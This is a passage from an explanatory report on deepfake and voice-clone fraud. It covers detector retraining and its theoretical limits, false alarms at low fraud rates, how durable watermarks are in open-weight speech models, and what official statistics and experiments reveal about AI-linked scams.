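Retraining can close much of the gap, sometimes with little data. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, using a category with only 71 authentic clips. On other kinds of scene, its AUROC rose from 66.5 to 96.8 per cent for the closed Grok Imagine and from 76.6 to 95.6 per cent for Google's closed Veo 3.1, although it had not been trained on clips from either.

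The improvement was uneven, and the retrained detector was slightly worse than before on Kling 3.0. Training on a second open generator, Wan 2.2, barely changed the average across all generators, and training on a third, LTX 2.3, lowered it. A detector maker cannot assume that samples from any given new generator will improve the detector, and has to check that an update does not worsen performance on other generators.

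Open weights helped in this experiment because the researchers could freely generate training clips with HunyuanVideo, whereas the platform they used to access the closed generators prohibited training on the output. This supports the VoiceCraft developers' argument for publishing, although a closed provider could also give detector makers samples and permission to train on them.

Speech detectors can also adapt to changes in a generator. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026), researchers changed part of a speech generator and then adapted a detector to the new output. The adapted detector recognised speech from both the changed and original versions. A rise in an old detector's errors may therefore mean only that the flaws in the generated speech have changed.

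The Podonos ranking gives a rough idea of how quickly detectors are improving. The leading system in May 2026 made errors on 1.95 per cent of clips, and the leader in October made errors on 0.07 per cent. But the test set is fixed, so these scores show improvement against generators from spring 2026. The set could not have included Zyphra's ZONOS3-Mini, which came out in November.

For a developer planning a staged release, early samples are worth providing because detector makers may need only weeks or months to learn a new generator's traces. Banks and phone companies then have to install the updated detector, and none of these experiments measured how long that takes.

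### Is there a theoretical limit?

Retraining works only while some difference remains between authentic and synthetic items. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues derived an upper limit on detection. They wrote about text, but the mathematics applies equally to speech and video:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV stands for total variation distance, which measures how different synthetic content is from authentic content. Any rule for flagging items can be scored by subtracting the share of authentic items it flags from the share of synthetic items it flags. TV is the highest score that any possible rule can achieve. It is 0 if synthetic and authentic items follow the same distribution, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap.

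The formula follows from this definition. At any threshold, a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, and the true-positive rate can never exceed 100 per cent. Averaging the highest possible true-positive rate over all false-positive rates gives the limit on AUROC. If TV is 0.2, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At that TV, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of authentic items could catch at most 21 per cent of the fakes. Passing authentic and fake recordings through the same phone codec can reduce TV but never increase it.

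Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to a single sample, and that detection improves with more samples from the same source as long as TV is above zero. Suppose TV is 0.2 and a detector is right 60 per cent of the time on both authentic and synthetic clips. If it examines 101 independent clips that are either all authentic or all synthetic, and goes with the majority of its verdicts, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

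This reply helps a platform that can examine hundreds of videos from one account. It helps much less with a single phone call, because the victim may hear only a minute of speech. The sentences in that call share the same voice, generator and line, so a detector that misses one may well miss the next.

Neither paper determines TV for any current voice cloner. Neural Defend's result suggests that it is still close to 1 for the clean speech in the Podonos test, since no detector could separate real from cloned speech so well if the two overlapped much. Older detectors therefore fail on such speech mostly because they are out of date, and retraining can reduce those failures. Berisha and colleagues expect noise, compression and better synthesis to leave some errors that no training can remove, but they do not estimate how many would occur on a phone call.

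### Rare fakes and false alarms

Even a detector that keeps up with new generators can raise mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. In the earlier bank example, the detector caught 90 per cent of cloned voices and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine callers. One call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, and about one alarm in twelve was correct. If only 100 calls in a million used a cloned voice, the same detector would catch about 90 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine callers, so about one alarm in 112 would be correct.

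| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 100 | 90 |
| Genuine callers | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only about one alarm in 112 is correct. If staff spent five minutes on each, they would need about 840 hours to find 90 clones, and 10 would still get through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the losses and on what happens to a flagged caller. An extra security question is a minor inconvenience, but a blocked account can do real harm to an innocent customer.

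For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine caller in 11,000. Neural Defend's published false-positive rate is about one in 1,000. If that rate held on phone calls and the detector caught every clone, the bank would get 100 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The bank could manage that many extra checks, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of fraud.

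Berisha and colleagues therefore recommend using detectors to trigger further checks, and advise against relying mainly on them to approve financial transactions. This affects the case for requiring a detector before release, because a developer might show that a detector works well in a laboratory without showing that any bank would use it to stop a payment.

### What a detectability test would have to specify

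Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *TalkingHeadBench*, proposed a way for developers to measure the detectability of their own output. Their benchmark covers synthetic videos of people talking. They planned to provide software that would let the creators of a new generator run this measurement, to rank generators as well as detectors, and to update both lists every six months. A similar service for speech could give a developer useful information before publishing a voice cloner, but the result would depend on several choices:

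- **Detectors.** The test should use a panel of current detectors, including commercial ones, because a generator that escapes one may not escape another. It should report results before and after the detector makers have trained on samples of the new model. The first figure describes the risk on the day of release, and the second shows how much of the gap is temporary.
- **False-positive rate.** An overall score can hide failure at a usable threshold. One detector in TalkingHeadBench had an AUROC of 99 per cent on a generator's videos but caught only 6 per cent of them when it could wrongly flag just 0.1 per cent of authentic ones.
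- **Authentic recordings.** For a bank, these should be ordinary phone conversations in the languages its customers speak. There must also be enough of them. If a detector makes no errors on n recordings, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in 11,000 would take some 33,000 recordings without a single false alarm.
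- **Synthetic recordings.** A fraudster can generate several clips and keep the most convincing. Xiong and colleagues discarded about 63 per cent of their videos, mostly for visible flaws. A test should say whether it covers typical output or only the best of it, and how long each clip is.
- **Transmission.** A voice cloner needs testing through landline, mobile and internet codecs, and a video generator after the compression that platforms apply.
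- **Modified versions.** For an open-weight model, the test should include copies that independent testers have adapted.
- **Comparison.** To help assess marginal risk, the same panel should also test the voice cloners that people can already download.

An independent party should run the test, because a developer eager to publish could choose weak authentic recordings or favourable detectors. Developers with unlimited access to the test could also use their scores to make their output harder to detect. Podonos limits detector companies to one submission a month and keeps its labels private. A testing service for generators could limit submissions in the same way and withhold the scores of individual clips.

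The result would also need a date, because detectors may improve after the test and users may modify the model in ways the testers did not try. Repeating the test every six months would show banks whether their detectors still worked.

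## Whether a watermark can survive in a downloadable model

A watermark detector looks for a signal that the developer chose, so it does not have to learn the flaws of each new generator, but it works only while the watermark is still present. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared a watermark called AudioSeal with a passive classifier on speech from a generator called Voicebox. At first, neither detector made any errors. When the authentic recordings had also passed through speech-synthesis software, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70 and 91 per cent, while the watermark detector still made no errors.

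### Three places to put a mark

A developer can put a mark in the file's metadata, in a separate step of the published code, or in the weights themselves.

Metadata is a poor way to mark the output of a downloaded model, because the user's own software writes the file and the user decides whether it includes a record of its origin. Honest users lose the record too. *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (Jin, 2026), an announcement from the speech company Resemble AI, lists compression, editing and format conversion among the ordinary steps that strip it.

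Most speech watermarks are added by a second program after the model has produced the finished sound wave. Resemble AI's open voice cloner Chatterbox adds a mark called PerTh this way by default. Miso Labs' *Miso TTS 8B*, another open voice cloner, downloads its watermarking program separately when the user first runs the model. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) point out in *NeuMark-Native* that users can skip the watermarking step. Their scheme adds the mark before the model has turned its internal codes into sound, which helps the mark survive later processing. But the scheme leaves the speech model's weights unchanged, so the mark still depends on extra code.

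A mark in the weights needs no extra step. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, put one in the decoder, the part of a speech model that produces the final sound wave. They first train a small set of adjustments that make the decoder's output carry a 16-bit message, and then add these permanently to the original weights:

W′ = W₀ + BSA

W₀ is a block of the original weights, B and A are the trained adjustments, and S encodes the message. The developer publishes only W′ and can put a different message in each version without retraining. The watermark lowers sound quality only slightly, from 3.25 for the unmarked decoder to 3.21 on a standard scale.

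Users of such a model have no setting that turns the mark off, but they have the weights, and any further training can change the ones that carry the mark. Ren and colleagues describe their mark as impossible for users to delete, but they leave tests against attackers with full access to the model for future work. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that determined users can remove current marks from models they have downloaded, including marks in the weights. It is less clear how many marks survive ordinary use.

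### How AudioSeal marks speech and finds the mark

AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta, Inria and Kyutai developed, uses two neural networks. The first takes a recording s and produces a much quieter sound wave δ of the same length. The program adds the two together:

marked recording = s + δ

The second network is the detector. The researchers trained both at once on one-second clips of speech, rewarding the first network for making a mark listeners would not notice and the second for finding it. The first network learned to hide the mark under louder sounds of similar pitch, where human hearing tends to miss it. During training, the researchers also added noise, filtered the sound, changed its speed and replaced parts of the marked clips with unmarked audio, so the detector learned to find marks in damaged recordings and to locate a marked passage within a longer one.

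To check a recording, the detector gives each of its T samples (16,000 per second) a value Dₜ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the mark is present. It then averages them:

score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T) / T

The detector flags the recording if the score exceeds a threshold τ, normally 0.5. Because the score comes from a trained network, an operator has to measure the false-positive rate on unmarked recordings and raise τ until that rate is acceptable. In one experiment, San Roman and colleagues set the rate at one in 1,000.

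Researchers tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips, each ten seconds long. MP3 and AAC compression caused no errors. After white noise was added, the detector found 86 per cent of the marks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the unmarked clips. After a filter removed the lower frequencies, it found 82 per cent but wrongly flagged 60 per cent, which makes it useless on such clips. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each kind of damage. A bank would not know what had happened to a recording, so it would need one threshold for every kind.

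With a mark that carries a message, the false-positive rate can be calculated. Suppose that a detector reading unmarked speech gets each of P2Mark's 16 bits right by chance half the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least k bits match the developer's message is

P = [C(16, k) + C(16, k+1) + … + C(16, 16)] / 2¹⁶

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits from 16. A perfect match would occur by chance once in 65,536 unmarked recordings. Accepting 14 or more matching bits would raise the rate to about one in 480. Real detectors may not behave so neatly: San Roman and colleagues warn that developers often train message readers only on marked audio, which can make the reported detection rates too high.

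*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports its results as a p-value, the probability that unmarked speech would produce a signal at least as strong. A threshold of p = 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On speech from the open model CosyVoice3, the paper's watermark had a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A simpler version had a p-value of 0.03, so it would not have been detected at that threshold.

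San Roman and colleagues found that attackers could defeat AudioSeal much more easily if they had the detector's weights, and concluded that developers should keep the weights private. This complicates proposals to give everyone a detector. A developer could let people submit recordings to a detector on its own servers, but a bank that wanted to check customers' calls would have to send them to another company. Resemble AI instead published PerTh's detector, so anyone can check a recording privately.

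### What further training does to a mark

The best measurements of watermarks in model weights come from text generators. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put five kinds of mark into the language model Llama 2, changed the model as users commonly do, and checked 100 passages from each changed version. They set the detectors to flag 5 per cent of unmarked text. The table gives the results for the weakest and strongest marks.

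| Change to the model | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 81–99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits, to save memory | 77–100% |
| Removing half the weights | 76–100% (four marks) |
| Light further training on mathematics | 47–99% |
| Full further training on mathematics | 12–69% |
| Full further training on general web text | 10–29% |

Shrinking a model does little harm to its watermark because the methods are designed to preserve the model's output, which includes the mark. Further training on unmarked text does weaken the watermark, because it teaches the model to write like that text. After such training, the detector flagged 10 per cent of passages from the model with the weakest mark, compared with the 5 per cent it would have flagged with no mark. Users can weaken the watermark this way even if they are training the model for an unrelated purpose.

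The training results come from 2,500 steps. The mathematics figures are for the model's general writing, and Gloaguen and colleagues found a much weaker mark in its mathematical writing. If speech models behave similarly, adapting a voice cloner to a new language could weaken the mark most in that language.

Newer watermarks survive further training better than older ones, but they still weaken. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), after 1,500 steps of training on mathematics, the detector found the new mark in 37 per cent of passages at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, compared with 23 per cent for the best older mark. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the figures were 17 and 8 per cent. *MarkTune* (2025) reports substantial detection after the same number of steps on general web text, with two older marks doing worse. In *OpenStamp* (2026), the new mark outlasted three others, but all four weakened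 over 2,500 steps.

A developer can make a mark more durable by training the model on marked material for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on a small GPT-2 model, using about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of the standard 40 million. After further training on mathematics, the detector found the mark in 91 to 96 per cent of passages from the models trained for longer, compared with 66 per cent from the standard one. After further training on general text, the rates were closer, at 79 to 84 per cent and 73 per cent. The researchers doubt that the method is practical for large models, because it is expensive and the marks still fade.

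The location of the mark may matter more for speech. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes tests on image generators. Like many speech models, these have one part that composes the content and a decoder that renders it. When the mark was in the composing part, further training on just 50 unmarked images reduced the share of message bits read correctly to between 65 and 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Changes to the composing part did not affect a mark in the decoder.

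P2Mark also puts its mark in the decoder. A university adapting a voice cloner to a neglected language might retrain only the part that turns text into sound codes, so the mark could survive in the unchanged decoder. This is a hopeful guess, because Ren and colleagues did not test P2Mark after further training.

### What a phone call does to a mark

A mark that survives in the model must also survive transmission to the listener. Ren and colleagues tested several marks on speech reduced to the band between 0.5 and 1.5 kilohertz, which is narrower than a traditional phone line. The detector still read AudioSeal's message perfectly, but it read only 72 to 76 per cent of P2Mark's bits correctly. If 76 per cent of bits are read correctly and errors are independent, only about 22 per cent of clips would have the 14 matching bits required in the earlier example. P2Mark might do better on a phone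 line, which carries more of the sound, but the tests did not include a phone codec.

In the same tests, AudioSeal's detector read only 63 per cent of the message bits after AAC compression, although San Roman and colleagues had found that AAC did not affect detection of the mark itself. A mark can remain detectable after its message becomes unreadable, and the two teams may also have used different settings.

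Watermarks are harder to preserve through newer audio software. Neural codecs, which compress speech into codes and then resynthesise it, may discard a watermark as unnecessary detail. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, report that existing watermarks fail after neural codecs and noise-reduction software, which people routinely use to store, transmit and process sound. Their own watermark survives better because they trained it on such distortions. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that the choice of codec in training affects how well a watermark survives other codecs. Training with Mimi and SNAC, two efficient, high-quality codecs, also helped the watermark survive codecs it had not encountered.

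A real call can combine damage from several sources, such as background noise, a codec and noise reduction. *GAMW* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately a detector read a 16-bit message after such combinations. Its watermark beat the best existing one by 9 percentage points after one kind of damage and by 23.5 after several combined, so testing one kind at a time can hide large differences between watermarks. *CallShield* (2026) studied a watermark that a genuine caller adds to prove who is speaking. Recovery declined gradually as distortion rose from typical telephone noise to stress-test levels.

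Developers' own figures are hard to compare. Jin says that Resemble AI designed PerTh to survive telephone codecs and that detection is nearly perfect on unmodified output, but admits that the company has not yet published systematic results against deliberate attacks. Resemble AI's *Resemble Text-to-Speech* gives a detection accuracy of about 95 per cent, while the company's *Models overview* gives a "decode accuracy" of 99.9 per cent for the same watermark. These may be different measures, and a bank would need to know which one applied to its phone lines.

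### Labelling most content and stopping a fraudster

Whether these survival rates are good enough depends on what the watermark is for. In 2024, Srinivasan thought that watermarks could realistically identify most AI-generated content from popular models but would be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Someone who posts a synthetic narration usually has no reason to avoid a watermark. If 90 per cent of such clips came from tools that add watermarks, 80 per cent of those watermarks survived and the platform checked every upload, it would recognise 72 per cent of the clips, which would be enough for a useful labelling system.

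Fraudsters can choose their tools, and they often use channels that nobody checks. Suppose that 40 per cent of fraudulent clips come from tools that add a mark, 70 per cent of those marks survive, and somebody checks 20 per cent of all the clips with the right detector. The share caught is

0.40 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.056

or 5.6 per cent. Of 1,000 fraudulent clips, 400 start with a mark, 280 still have it on arrival, and the checks catch 56.

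A perfectly durable mark would raise the share to only 8 per cent. Checking every clip would raise it to 28 per cent, and doing both would raise it to 40 per cent. It could go no higher, because the other 60 per cent of clips never had a mark. If fraudsters switched tools so that only 10 per cent of their clips started with a mark, the share without either improvement would fall from 5.6 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

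If a bank checked all million calls in the earlier example with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, it would find 28 of the 100 cloned voices and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Requiring a perfect match with a 16-bit message would cut the false alarms to about 15, if the chance calculation holds, but the detector would miss more of the damaged watermarks.

### Do fraudsters keep the default?

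Supporters of default marks reply that many users never change a default, so a removable mark can still cover a lot of speech. Jin argues that Chatterbox's mark adds very little overhead and that marking every output by default makes the signal useful at scale.

Some people who redistribute open voice cloners keep the watermark. BigBlueCeiling's *MisoTTS bf16*, a repackaged version of the Miso model, retains it, as does multimodalart's public demonstration, *Miso TTS 8B*. But a watermark can also stop being the default without any bad intent. Resemble AI's *chatterbox turbo ONNX*, a version in another software format, makes it optional. Customers who run Chatterbox through NVIDIA's packaged version must ask Resemble AI for a key to add it.

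Many open models may not have a watermark by default. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the technical reports of 16 prominent open models, including image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned watermarks or other methods for tracing a model, though the researchers caution that developers may use safeguards without reporting them.

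There is less evidence about criminals. The closest comes from the study of computer-generated child abuse imagery described earlier, which found that users of Stable Diffusion had disabled its watermark. Casper and colleagues add that people modify open models for harmful purposes and share the results, so an offender doesn't need to know how to change a default.

Phone fraudsters may worry less about watermarks than people who share illegal images, who have good reason to fear that investigators will trace them. As long as few banks check for watermarks, many fraudsters may leave them in. They would have more reason to avoid them once banks started checking, so a survey of today's fraud could lead us to overestimate how useful watermarks would be.

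Ordinary users sometimes object to default watermarks too. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) cites press reports that some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude cancelled their subscriptions over its text watermark, and that "watermark removers" spread online, though almost none could be shown to work. These reports concern text from a hosted service, so they reveal little about voice fraud, but they suggest that more people want to avoid a watermark than know how to.

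None of these works measures how many fraudulent voice clips carry a mark. Banks and police could start with PerTh, because its detector is public, and run it on recordings of known fraud calls to see how many still carried Chatterbox's mark on arrival. A low figure could mean that fraudsters used other tools or removed the mark, or that the phone line destroyed it. Testing clips from fraudsters' seized computers would help separate these explanations, because those files had not passed through a phone line.

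## How much cloned voices and faces contribute to fraud

Nobody has measured how many fraudulent clips carry a watermark, and it is almost as hard to find out how many frauds involve a cloned voice or face. Official statistics record what victims lost and whom the fraudster claimed to be, but rarely how the fraudster produced the voice.

### What the official figures count

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025. Reported losses were $3.5 billion, nearly 20 per cent more than in 2024 (FTC, 2026). According to Agostino (2026), most of the reports involved no loss, and about $1 billion went to people posing as businesses, often banks. About $920 million more went to people posing as government agencies (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026).

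These categories do not separate cloned voices from ordinary ones, and some of the growth is unrelated to voices. For example, reports of government impersonation rose by 40 per cent, partly because of messages demanding payment for overdue road tolls.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first gave a separate total for AI in its annual report for 2025. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that 22,364 complaints "contained references to" AI, with losses of $893 million. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so those that mentioned AI made up about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

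The table sets the AI-linked losses in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* beside IC3's totals for each crime.

| Crime | All reported losses | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | over $19 million | 2% |
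| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Fake investments account for about 70 per cent of the AI-linked losses. An investment fraudster may put a deepfake of a celebrity in an advertisement, but may also use AI only to write messages. In business email compromise, a fraudster tricks a firm into paying the wrong account, usually by posing as a manager or supplier. The AI-linked losses from this fraud include cases with machine-written emails as well as cloned voices. Calls in which fraudsters used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million.

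### Why the AI count is wrong in both directions

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum, and the FBI says the figure may be too low. Many victims never report the fraud. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones. Victims who do file a complaint have no reason to mention AI if they never suspected a clone.

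But the figure is a minimum only if every mention of AI is correct and the AI was essential to the fraud. Victims usually have to guess whether AI was used. In The Decoder's *Scammers use 15-second clip to create AI voice clone*, the lawyer Jay Shooster describes how a caller imitating him nearly persuaded his father to pay $30,000 in bail money. Shooster suspects that the fraudsters cloned his voice from 15 seconds of a television interview. He may well be right, but people fell for such calls before voice cloning existed, and without a recording nobody can check whether the voice was cloned.

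People who listen for AI in a suspicious call tend to mistake human callers for synthetic ones. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) found that participants correctly identified about 70 per cent of synthetic callers but only 24 to 46 per cent of human callers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scam calls use a synthetic voice and that victims judge them as the participants did. They would correctly identify 35 synthetic callers but mistake more than 500 human callers for AI, so at most about one in sixteen of the callers they identified as AI would be. Real victims are less suspicious than people in an experiment about AI, and only one complaint in 45 to the FBI mentions AI at all. Complaints that fail to mention AI when it was used may therefore outnumber those that mention it wrongly, but we cannot tell from the complaints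 by how much.

Companies that sell fraud prevention also have a reason to emphasise AI. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that AI helps criminals succeed more often, but don't say how many frauds involved AI. The City AM article *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* attributes the increase in British fraud losses to AI, although the banks' figures have no AI category.

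### British impersonation losses have fallen

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, collects confirmed losses from its members. It counts each defrauded account as one case and excludes failed attempts. Its figures are therefore a more reliable record of money lost than American complaints, though they do not record how the fraudster made the voice. Losses have fallen steeply in the three categories closest to impersonation fraud.

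| The fraudster posed as | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m | 6,016 |
| Another organisation | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m | 18,435 |
| A chief executive or senior manager | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m | 197 |
| Total | £227.5m | £117.0m | £98.0m | 24,648 |

Impersonation fraud losses recorded by British banks fell by 57 per cent in four years, while voice cloners became better and cheaper. This is evidence against the claim that cloning has caused a wave of such fraud. Cloning may still have caused some of the remaining losses, and losses might have fallen further without it. UK Finance attributes much of the decline in police and bank impersonation to public campaigns and to warnings that customers see before they pay.

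The wave could be recorded under other categories in the data. The definitions do not clearly cover a caller who poses as a relative. Investment fraud rose by 40 per cent to £221.5 million, and some of those cases could have started with a deepfake advertisement. UK Finance attributes the growth to fraudulent adverts and social media posts but does not record how many used synthetic faces. The origin of many frauds is also uncertain. In a subset of authorised payments, frauds that began by phone or text fell from 45 per cent of losses in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025, but the share of unknown origin rose from 4 to 24 per cent.

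### The Arup fraud and two other cases

In the best-known deepfake fraud, in January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about confidential payments and was suspicious of it. According to the security company Brandefense, the employee then joined a video call where deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several familiar colleagues confirmed the story, and afterwards made fifteen transfers worth $25.6 million. In February 2024, *Deepfake Scams Expose Employers to Big Risks* (Maurer, 2024) described a fraud of this kind as one of the most brazen yet.

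eMazzanti, an IT services company, describes the meeting as a live video conference. Hong Kong police suggested something simpler. Baron Chan, a senior superintendent, told reporters in February 2024 that he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos beforehand and used AI to add false voices. If he was right, the employee was watching prepared footage, and the fraudsters did not need software that could hold a conversation behind a colleague's face. A test of detectors for meeting software would then have to include prepared videos as well as live imitations.

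The faked video call probably caused Arup's loss. The employee distrusted the written message and paid only after seeing and hearing what appeared to be colleagues, and human impersonators could hardly have passed for several people the employee knew. A single fraud this large can also distort a year's figures. Arup lost about £20 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than three times what all British victims of chief-executive fraud lost in 2025.

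An attempt to defraud the carmaker Ferrari failed. The caller imitated the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the executive who answered became suspicious. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

More is known about how the clip was made in a case that did not involve theft. In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant was behind the calls and that a man was paid $150 to make the recording with a commercial cloning service. We know the method because the authorities identified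 the people involved, which is much harder when an anonymous caller has disappeared with the money.

### How often listeners accept a clone

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers and tested the clones on 604 listeners. In one experiment, 304 people heard two recordings in a row, with different words in each, and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic.

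| Pair of recordings | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real recordings of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or synthetic. They were right about 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People are therefore much worse at judging whether a voice is real than at judging whose it is, which helps a clone pass as the person it copies.

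Listeners mistake a clone for the real person far more often than they mistake a stranger with a similar voice. But the strangers in the experiment are only a rough substitute for human impersonators, because they were not trying to imitate anyone and could not blame a bad line or tears for sounding different. The listeners also did not know the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. A mother knows her son's voice much better than those listeners knew the speakers', but she is not expecting a fake, and Barrington and colleagues note that people may pay less attention to a voice in real life than in a study.

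A real conversation may be harder to fake than a short recording. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy at telling real speech from synthetic was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers could not say whether the length or the lack of a script made the difference.

Other experiments also found that people are unreliable judges, but they differ on how unreliable. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people identified both synthetic faces and synthetic voices better than chance. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that cloned voices seem more human than real ones, although some synthetic faces do seem more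 human than real faces. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people correctly classified only 37.5 per cent of the scam-call openings they heard. That study used just two synthetic and two human voices, so the result may depend heavily on which four the researchers chose.

### Does a clone make people pay?

People who believe a cloned voice is real may still not send money. In the largest experiment on compliance, Heiding and colleagues recruited 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one scenario, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 per cent said they would or might. For a cloned-voice call from a sister in distress, the figure was 36 per cent, and the odds of complying were 5.3 times those for a call about a MasterCard account.

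The sister's call differed from the MasterCard call in its story as well as its voice, so cloning may not explain all of the large difference in compliance. A human reading an appeal for a donation persuaded about 33 per cent of listeners. The best synthetic voices did about as well as humans delivering the same kind of scam. Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than anything else, including how human the voice sounded. Participants also had nothing to lose by their answers, since they were not sending money and the sister was not their own.

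*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a smaller study, came closer to a real call. It recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and had the other person receive a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. It found the combination highly persuasive. But no group heard a different voice or saw an unknown number, so the study cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

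One experiment, a trust game reviewed in the legal journal Jotwell, did assign voices at random. Some participants heard a message from the other player in a clone of their own voice, and others heard it in a random voice. Hearing their own voice made participants significantly more willing to send money, while telling them the other player was an AI made no noticeable difference. The reviewer warns against drawing broad conclusions from one stylised game. A fraudster would also rarely have a reason to imitate a victim's own voice when calling them.

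None of these studies measures the effect of cloning, which would require giving people the same request from a clone of a relative, a human impersonator and a text message. Researchers could run such a test with families who had agreed to receive unannounced calls, using a harmless request and the same caller number each time. They would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10 to 15 per cent.

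### Persuasion, cost and new victims

Cloning could increase fraud by making each attempt more likely to succeed, by making attempts cheaper, or by exposing people and firms that fraudsters could not previously deceive. A simple formula shows why the first two are easy to confuse. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, brings in L dollars when it succeeds and costs c dollars, the fraudster's expected profit is

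profit per attempt = pL − c.

If one call in 500 succeeds and brings in $2,000, the average call earns $4. A fraudster whose human callers cost $5 per call would then lose $1 on each call. A clone that doubled the success rate would turn that loss into a $3 profit. Automation that cut the cost to 50 cents per call would produce a $3.50 profit with no change in the success rate, and the fraudster could then make many more calls.

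The evidence that cloning raises the success rate of fraud is suggestive at best. Barrington and colleagues show that a clone can pass for a particular person, and at Arup the faked colleagues overcame an employee's suspicion. But the compliance experiments do not isolate the effect of the cloned voice, and the synthetic voices that Heiding and colleagues tested mostly did about as well as human callers, not better.

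The evidence on cost is better. Heiding and colleagues point out that the need for human callers has traditionally limited voice fraud. They estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while several AI systems would earn $1 to $3, and they conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. But they also estimate that such a system would cost about $16,000 to build and would have to make calls continuously for between seven months and nearly two years to earn that back.

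Comparing automation with American wages also overstates how much many fraudsters would save. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminal networks that run compounds staffed by trafficking victims, whose labour costs the networks far less. Automation might still let these networks call in more languages or expand faster. Cheaper models would increase the savings from automation, so the comparison could change quickly.

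Most of this saving does not depend on copying anyone's voice. An automated caller that claims to work for a bank can use any convincing voice, because the customer does not know what the bank's staff sound like. Withholding voice cloning from a speech model would not prevent that fraud. A detector of synthetic speech might catch it, but would also flag legitimate automated calls from banks and clinics.

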